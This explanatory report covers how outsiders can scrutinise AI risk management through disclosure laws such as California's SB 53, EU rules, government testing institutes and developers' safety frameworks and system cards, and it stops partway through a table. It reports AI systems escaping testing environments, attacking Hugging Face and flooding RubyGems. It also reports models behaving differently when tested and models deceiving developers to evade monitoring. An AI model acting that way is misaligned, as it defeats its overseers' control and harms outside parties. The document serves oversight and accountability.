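# What the public can see of AI risk management, and how to scrutinise it

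## What can be seen of AI risk management, and by whom

AI risk management means finding out how an artificial intelligence system could cause harm, and keeping that harm unlikely or small. Most of the public argument is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. Governments, frontier developers and infrastructure providers all say they manage the risks of these models. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Infrastructure providers are the companies that supply the chips, data centres, cloud computing and model hosting on which AI runs.

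A journalist, a legislator's aide or a citizen who wants to test such a statement usually has only the public record, which is everything an outsider can lawfully obtain without special access. It includes published documents, official filings, court papers, records released on request and press reports. That record has grown. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, counts 12 companies that published or updated a plan in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. It also finds little evidence on how well risk management works in practice, partly because there is too little monitoring and incident reporting to assess it.

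### From finding a risk to responding to it

Bengio and colleagues divide risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance, meaning the rules and responsibilities for the other three. This means a company has to find the risk, measure it, limit it, watch for failures and respond to them. Most frontier developers that publish a plan cover the risk that a model helps someone with no scientific training make a biological weapon, and this risk can illustrate each step.

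To find the risk, staff and outside biologists work out how the harm could come about, a process called threat modelling. They trace the path from idea to weapon, note where a novice would get stuck, and ask whether a model could get the novice past that point. To measure the risk, the developer gives the model questions and planning tasks, and asks a group playing the attacker (a red team) to try to get dangerous help from it. The developer then compares the results with a threshold set in advance.

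Developers often limit the risk through an if-then commitment. If the model can meaningfully help novices to create and use such weapons, then the developer will guard it more tightly against theft, restrict what users can get from it and monitor its use in real time. This monitoring is how the developer watches for failure, with software and staff checking for users who have bypassed the restrictions. When they find one, the developer responds by closing the account, repairing the gap and, if the gap is serious, withdrawing the model or alerting the authorities. It then updates the threat model with what it has learned.

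In 2025, several developers announced that early warning tests had raised an alert, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model had crossed a threshold. They added safeguards as a precaution. Outsiders could follow this because developers now commonly publish results from the tests they run before release. Developers do the monitoring and response work later, mostly inside the company, and make far less of it public.

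### Who holds the information

Developers know the most, because they have the model, the full test results and the logs of how people use it, and they know the internal arguments over whether to release it. They also know about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that developed it, often before or without public release. Infrastructure providers know who rents their machines and how much computing each customer uses, but not necessarily what a customer's model is doing. Regulators have the information the law entitles them to demand and whatever companies choose to tell them.

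Outside evaluators are people or organisations not employed by the developer who test its models or examine its safety practices. They see what the developer agrees to show them. Nobody has all the information, and Bengio and colleagues describe information sharing as fragmented between developers, infrastructure providers and deployers (businesses that build AI into their own services).

These are the main documents that each group writes or commissions:

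| Group | Document | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Safety framework | The developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks across its models. |
| Developers | System card, or model card | The developer reports the tests, risks and safeguards of one particular model. |
| Developers | Transparency report | In California law this is the required version of a system card; in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme, companies use the same name for an account of their risk management as a whole. |
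| Developers | Model specification | The developer describes how a model should behave in various situations. |
| Developers | Incident report | The developer describes an event in which its AI caused harm or could have; a "critical safety incident" is one that California's SB 53 obliges it to report to the state. |
| Regulators | Code of practice or guidance | A public body explains how companies can meet their duties, as in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. |
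| Regulators | Enforcement decision | The regulator records a breach and the penalty or remedy it has imposed. |
| Infrastructure providers | Acceptable use policy | The provider lists what customers may not do with its services; developers write such policies for their models too. |
| Infrastructure providers | Security audit report | An outside auditor examines the provider's security controls, usually for customers and not for the public. |
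| Infrastructure providers | Investor filing | A provider with listed shares tells investors about its business, its spending and the risks to both. |

Developers began producing much of their paperwork under voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to keep. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks.

### Five things called transparency

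People use "transparency" to mean at least five things. Disclosure means somebody has published something. Access means somebody may look at the material behind it, and verification means somebody has checked it. Legibility is how well a non-specialist can find, understand and act on a disclosure. Accountability means a failure has consequences for whoever is responsible.

Suppose a developer publishes a system card stating that its newest model stays below the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. This is disclosure, but nobody outside the company can see the test questions or the answers. After complaints, the developer gives a university team three days of access to the transcripts, which is enough time to read them but not to repeat the tests. Later the developer lets the team back for a month, and the researchers rerun everything and find that the model is over the threshold.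 This is verification, but the results are ninety pages of statistics that a legislator's aide cannot use. The finding becomes legible when a reporter persuades one of the researchers to explain the statistics, then writes a single page that anyone can follow, saying that the company has released a model that exceeds its own limit. But if no law forbids the release, no customer leaves and no manager answers for it, the company keeps selling the model and there is no accountability.

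The case is invented, but the gaps in it are familiar. Bengio and colleagues report that red teams often miss faults, especially when their access or resources are limited. A clean result from a short visit is therefore weak reassurance. On legibility, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave a medical parallel in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* She said that hospitals hand patients consent forms that many cannot understand, and that the signature protects the doctor from liability but tells the patient nothing. The philosopher Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, imagines an economist who puts raw spreadsheets on a public server, where anyone can download them but hardly anyone can use them to make a decision. On consequences, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, cites earlier research in which organisations often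 kept their bad practices until public pressure or government scrutiny forced a change.

The five do not always come in that order. A regulator can inspect and fine a company in private, which gives verification and accountability without disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as one in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify it. Under such an arrangement, citizens may well see a company's claims without ever seeing the government's verification of them.

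### Four kinds of evidence

Anyone who claims to manage a risk can support the claim with four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: a promise, a written procedure, a test result or a record of what happened in use. In the weapons example, the promise is a public statement that the company will not release a dangerously helpful model without strong safeguards. The procedure is the part of its safety framework that sets the threshold and the tests and names the person who decides. A test result is a score or a red team's report on one model. The record includes how many misuse attempts monitoring caught, how long the attempts it missed went unnoticed, which accounts the company closed and which releases it delayed.

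Promises and procedures cannot show that anyone is managing the risk, because a company that runs every test in its framework and a company that runs none can publish the same text. O'Neill explains why this matters in practice. Untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, since a false commitment gains them nothing if others detect it at once. A well-written policy is an easy way to hide it. Promises and procedures still matter as a standard to check the company against, because nobody could show that a company had crossed a threshold that was never written down.

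Test results are better evidence because they can come out badly, but they cover only one model, at one time, under artificial conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two. Some standard tests no longer separate one model from another because many models score near the top. When a red team finds nothing, the risk may still be high. Even a sound result doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers decide that themselves, and no established mechanism validates their decision before release.

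*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national arrangements for governing AI, similarly ranks arrangements with a record of use above arrangements alone. Its top grade for deployment controls requires "actual intervention records" as well as the arrangements themselves, and basic controls alone earn a much lower grade. It also counts signing a safety commitment separately from reporting publicly on its implementation.

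A developer that monitors poorly will log few incidents, so an empty log may reflect safe operation or poor monitoring. Evidence that originates outside the developer helps show which. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion that OpenAI then traced to its own agents.

### Public scrutiny or expert judgement

AI developers do not bear all the harm their products cause, and a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues point out. People outside the company bear the rest of the harm, so they have a reason to scrutinise how it manages risk and to ask for evidence. O'Neill's work on trust indicates what kind of evidence they need. She separates trust, an attitude that pollsters can measure, from trustworthiness, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a claim.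 Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with their savings while he was defrauding them. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says that the aim should be to place trust well and refuse it well, by judging whether people are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. If only specialists have evidence on those points, everyone else can only guess or copy other people's trust.

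The case for leaving AI risk management to experts is that public scrutiny can mislead the public and distort the experts' work. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, and challenge the assumption that whoever can see a system can also understand and govern it. According to the summary of their argument in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), they warn that visibility can create false confidence in systems too complex to comprehend and can even strengthen untrustworthy actors. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill argued that publicity can open the public to more kinds of deception. Nguyen quotes her explanation that people who know everything will become public "may massage the truth". He thinks the damage goes further, because experts may start to do only what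 they can justify to laypeople. His example is Charity Navigator, an American rating service that for years judged charities chiefly by low overheads. Donors found the measure sensible, and charities tried to meet it by cutting staff and administration they needed. An AI safety team could likewise neglect a subtle danger in favour of a test that makes a good headline.

These objections are serious, but they count more against bad disclosure than against public scrutiny. Ananny and Crawford sketch other forms of accountability that start from the limits of transparency, and they do not propose that outsiders stop looking. Nguyen accepts intrusive oversight where the consequences are serious and the threat of corruption is high. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, and commercial pressure gives some reason to worry about the second. Experts have to do most of the technical checking,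 because few citizens could interpret a red team's transcripts even with full access. But O'Neill rejected splitting the work into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", and the public still has to decide whether to believe the experts. To do that, it needs to know who checked, what they could see, who paid them and what the company did about their findings.

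## What the law makes public and what regulators keep confidential

California passed the first American law on severe risks from frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish some of what they know about these risks and file some of it confidentially with a state office, but they can keep the rest private. New York and the European Union divide the information in a broadly similar way.

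### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

The enacted text, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

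SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen because the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The documents that the act requires will therefore contain little evidence on discrimination or on harm to children's mental health.

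Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model falls under the act, because developers often don't disclose how much computing they used. The legislature seems to have foreseen this, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

### What developers must publish in California

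A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of internal deployment. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone who saved the old version can then compare the two and judge whether the justification accounts for the change.

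The act sets no capability threshold and prescribes no test. An earlier version would have required a protocol describing the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The enacted version requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each matter, so a vague framework may well comply. A precise framework carries more legal risk, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of such a breach over GPT-5.3-Codex.

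The other public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish with each new or substantially modified model. It must state the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card. The act requires only summaries, so a company can comply without releasing the test questions, the transcripts or the full assessment.

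A developer must publish a report when it deploys a model, which the act defines as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving an outside evaluator access does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything specifically about that model.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years. The act does not require them to send the full text to the state. Readers should at least find an explanation with each redaction in a framework, and if one is missing, it is worth asking the company why.

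### What only the state sees

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The public can read how a company says it approaches internal risk, because its published framework must cover it, but only the state receives the results.

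The other is the report of a critical safety incident. SB 53 defines this as any of four events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
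4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services. The report to the office needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal. The office must review developers'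 reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, and its accompanying recommendations for California point out that the first three events in the definition count only once serious harm has happened. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the developer would often have no duty to report the theft. The fourth event depends on whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, which LawAI thinks no developer can judge with confidence.

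The threshold for mandatory reporting is high. California officials said that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet it, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to leave out such an attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). It is also unclear whether the act covered the internal model chiefly responsible, because LawAI found no public data to confirm which side of the computing threshold it falls on.

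The California Public Records Act normally lets people request documents from state agencies, but the legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer to publish its own incident report, so a journalist can ask the company for a copy and, if it refuses, report that the refusal was the company's decision.

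A legislator's aide may have a better route to incident reports, because the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. LawAI notes that the act does not authorise them to share the internal-use summaries in this way.

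### What the first annual summaries will show

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of critical safety incidents. The act sets no separate deadline for the first summary. Each summary will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, but the act does not specify which figures to include. The office could reasonably give the total number of incidents, the number in each of the four categories, and the number that involved internal use, since developers must report all of this information.

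The summary will not name the developer or the model, or describe an incident in a way that would identify them. It must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only a few companies train models of this size, so even a breakdown by category could identify one of them, and the office may publish less as a result. The summary also excludes the assessments of internal risk.

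A low number of reported incidents will be as hard to interpret as a developer's empty incident log, and developers may also have decided that some incidents did not qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a serious event can fall outside the count. Legislators could ask how many reports came in, how many companies sent them, and how many came from the public.

The attorney general must produce a similar annual summary of whistleblower reports, also beginning on 1 January 2027. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The act itself does not protect them if they go to a journalist. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such warnings and share the warnings every quarter with officers and directors, except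 those a warning accuses. The act does not require anyone to make these internal warnings public.

### How California can check and punish

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but the penalty provision does not mention them.

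The rule on false statements may be the most useful one for outside readers. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, whether in a required document or elsewhere, such as an interview or blog post. The rule does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

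In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Governments that act before they have enough evidence may entrench bad policies, but waiting for it may leave people exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence for better policies later. The writers say California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, work out how to sort incident reports, and strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Two of them now have jobs close to this work, one at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

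For now, SB 53's "trust but verify" approach is much weaker on verification than on trust. LawAI finds nothing in the act that lets the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. A developer can also limit what the office learns about internal risk by assessing that risk less thoroughly. The state's justice department has general investigative powers, but the act adds few AI-specific ones. An early draft would have required independent audits from 2030. CalMatters shows that the legislature dropped this requirement, and that the draft would have exempted the audit summaries from public records requests.

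Litigation can reveal more than the disclosure law does. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint is public, and it alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The state still has to prove these allegations, but they are more specific than anything the annual summary may contain.

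### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report incidents to the state rather than to the public. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the final agreement in December 2025, she said a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and publish annual reports.

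CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, notes that developers often publish their safety plans in redacted form. It also finds that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections common in the other rules it compares. An employee in New York who thinks a published protocol leaves out something important would have to look for protection in another law.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the California and New York laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 was also the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An audit can give readers more reason to believe a published framework, but only if they can learn what the auditor examined and found.

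### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers far more than catastrophic risk. It requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can request and the public cannot. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate and reduce that risk, secure their models and report serious incidents.

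The EU's guidance on these duties, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is voluntary. OpenAI and other companies have signed it. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken their safeguards. California's rule is stricter on publication, because large developers must publish the framework itself.

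Reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office, and the Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. LawAI sees a problem with the Act's definition of a serious incident, which comes from rules for finished AI systems. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property here appears to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that damages only data could fall outside the definition.

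The Commission's guidelines and the Code extend reporting to serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither binds a court, although the Commission says it will base its enforcement on its guidelines. LawAI argues that this broader reading fits the purpose of the Act, since regulators cannot supervise dangers they do not know about. It also considers the law uncertain for models that a company uses only internally and has never placed on the EU market.

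OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and LawAI thinks the unclear definition may be part of the reason. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company reported an incident voluntarily or because it believed the law required it, so OpenAI's report of the intrusion is only modest evidence that the European reporting duty works. The public will probably not see either kind of report. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

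The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and made information requests that month. Under the Act, it can require providers to hand over documents and fine those that supply incorrect or misleading information. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential material they receive. It also lets them share information with regulators abroad, including American ones, so a foreign agency may see a provider's answers even when European citizens cannot.

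These are the main duties in California, New York and the EU, with the people who see the result:

| Where | What the company produces | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework, with reasons for material changes | Public, except for redactions |
| California | Transparency report on each new model | Public, except for redactions |
| California | Full risk assessments behind the published summaries | Nobody outside, unless the company agrees or an authority compels it |
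| California | Passages removed from published documents | Nobody outside as a rule; the company keeps them for five years |
| California | Critical safety incident report | Regulator; an anonymised summary follows each year |
| California | Summary of risk from internal deployment | Regulator |
| California | Warnings from staff through the internal channel | Nobody outside; officers and directors see them |
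| New York | Information about safety protocols | Public |
| New York | Incident report | Regulator |
| EU | Summary of training content | Public |
| EU | Technical documentation | Regulator, on request |
| EU, under the Code | Safety framework and model reports | Regulator; public summaries where necessary |
| EU | Serious incident report | Regulator |
| EU | Answers to the Commission's information requests | Regulator |

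### What the government testing institutes publish

Some governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines frontier models, often before release. It depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to block a release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, does similar work. Government evaluators' publications are worth following because GovAI lists these evaluators among the public's sources of information about recent AI incidents.

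The British institute publishes research, summaries of selected tests and Inspect, a free software tool for running evaluations. Its publications vary in how much they reveal about particular models. In May 2024 it released results for five models under colour names, so readers learned that all five were easy to trick into harmful answers but not who had made them. Later that year it and its American counterpart published joint reports on two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mostly describes progress across many models, which helps readers judge the general direction of risk but gives them little information about any single product.

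The institute said in 2024 that it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests, and that it publishes selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. It also said that it does not certify models as safe. When a developer advertises that the institute tested its model, readers still need to know what the test found.

CAISI has published the most detail about models it can obtain without a developer's permission. In September 2025 it compared American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, against 8 per cent for the American models. The evaluation is useful, but CAISI is an American government body and was comparing foreign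 products with domestic ones.

The public learns less about CAISI's private work with American companies. In 2024 its predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, but did not publish the agreements. Developers sometimes provide details. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British government has published broad memoranda of understanding with several developers, but these omit the detailed terms for pre-release testing. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell how long the testers had, which safeguards the developer switched off for them, or whether the developer could object to publication.

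### Registers of governments' own AI

Some governments keep public registers of the AI they use themselves. In Britain, central departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. A record explains what the tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people supervise it. The requirement is government policy, not statute. It exempts national security uses, and departments can withhold sensitive details.

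Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the policy became mandatory. The National Audit Office had already found in a 2024 survey that 37 per cent of 87 public bodies were using AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many ordinary office uses do not need a record, but the committee was concerned that departments had published so few. The register has grown since then, but a missing entry still does not show that a department has no such tool.

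American federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. The combined list released in December 2024 had more than 1,700 entries from 37 agencies. The intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses, so the inventories leave out some of the most consequential uses of AI in government.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, checked the earlier inventories in 2023. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses. Only five had supplied complete information for every use, and the other fifteen had gaps or errors in their inventories. Checks like this make a register more trustworthy because readers can judge how much to rely on its entries.

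The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to public benefits. Providers must register their systems, and public authorities must register their use of them. The public will not see entries on law enforcement, migration and border control, which go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The EU has postponed the main rules for all these uses to December 2027, so the number of entries today would give almost no indication of how many such systems are in service.

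### What California may change

The Hugging Face attack led Newsom to order a review of the state's AI safety laws. The Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, published the review in November 2026 as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that its recommendations need the legislature's approval to become law, and legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

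Several proposals would change what companies disclose. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the deadline for critical ones would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The governor's office, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says the state would set baseline standards for developers and could order a shutdown in an emergency. Licensed outside verifiers would check models against those standards and, UA.News reports, give regulators their unredacted findings.

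The 48-hour deadline would help the state warn other possible victims. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General of California, so a developer with 15 days to report could file long after such an attack had ended. But the present deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If the new deadline also runs from discovery, it will do little when a developer isn't monitoring for incidents. LawAI therefore recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself has asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

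Which incidents developers must report may matter more than the deadline for reporting them. LawAI would make developers report observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if nobody is hurt. It would also cover near misses, and frontier developers' models that fall below the computing threshold. GovAI also wants developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones.

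Most of this would give the state more information, but not necessarily the public. The unredacted findings, for instance, would go to regulators. LawAI proposes that the Office of Emergency Services publish anonymised findings when they are urgent as well as once a year, and that it have the power to investigate incidents and publish what it learns. A bill with those two provisions would give outsiders a timely official account of what went wrong, which they cannot get from SB 53.

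## How to read what AI developers publish about safety

Regulators keep most of what they receive confidential, so outsiders depend largely on what developers publish. The safety framework is the best document to read first, because it contains the company's own standard for judging everything else. Someone who starts with a system card will find pages of test results without knowing which result would have stopped the release.

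| Read | Question to ask | Usual weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | What has the company promised to do, and at what point? | The wording is so loose that almost nothing would break the promise. |
| 2. System card | What did the company find when it tested this model? | The company summarises its own tests and gives too little detail for anyone to repeat them. |
| 3. Periodic risk report | How large is the risk across all the company's models, including those it uses only internally? | The company decides what to cover, and the most sensitive evidence stays out. |
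| 4. Incident posts | What has gone wrong in practice? | The company chooses which incidents to describe and gives its own version of them. |
| 5. Securities filings | What does the company tell people who might sue it for misleading them? | The company writes about harm to investors, mostly in terms of what could happen. |

The framework and the system card may be enough to answer a question about one model. The other three are more useful for judging how a company behaves over time.

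### What a safety framework commits a company to

The first step is to check that you have the right document, because a company may have more than one. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore carry no penalty. A reporter who finds a broken promise should check whether the compliance framework also contains it before calling the breach illegal.

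In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They drew up 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 per cent, if its framework never mentioned the subject, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises earned more than statements that a company "may consider" something.

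| Part of risk management | Median score | Highest score | Score for combining every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice already in use on every criterion would score three times the present median, as the last column shows. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without needing new science.

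Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. All twelve companies score below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they will accept, often because they rely on words such as "severe" without defining them. On loss of control, companies mostly describe research they intend to do rather than safeguards. Seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic describes a role like chief risk officer in any detail.

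Several companies also measure their risk against their competitors' risk. If the whole industry lowered its standards, each of these companies could still claim to be keeping its promise.

A reader can test any sentence in a framework by asking what the company would have to do to break it. Nothing would break a statement that the company "may consider" pausing development. If the company instead promises to pause when a model completes a named task, continuing after that point would break the promise, and outsiders might be able to tell.

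Earlier versions are also worth looking for, because they can show what a developer removed. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, which xAI published in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a cautious one with a thin framework. They gave credit for having a threshold, even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can look up any of them. Anthropic's grade applies to a version of its voluntary policy that it replaced in February 2026.

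Other graders reach different rankings because they measure different things. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, by 21 per cent to 20, because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. Neither ranking is wrong, but a headline saying Meta is "safer than Google" would misreport both.

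### Working through a system card

A company's case for releasing a model has five parts: a threshold, a test, a result, a safeguard and a decision. Finding each part in that order can make a long system card and its charts easier to follow.

One outcome that Meta's framework aims to prevent is an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Suppose another developer uses that outcome as its threshold. The system card for its new model reports that, with safeguards switched off, the model broke into a simulated network in two of 20 attempts. With a filter that blocks hacking requests switched on, it never got in. The company concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it with the filter on and with monitoring of users' accounts.

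| Part | What a reader can check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether the card and the framework use the same wording, and whether earlier versions differ | Why the company drew the line there |
| Test | Whether the card gives the number of attempts, the tools and time allowed, and the version of the model | Whether the simulated network resembles a real one, and whether staff tried hard to make the model succeed |
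| Result | Whether the figures support the conclusion | Whether the figures are accurate and complete |
| Safeguard | Whether the released product refuses similar requests | How often the filter fails, and what the monitoring catches |
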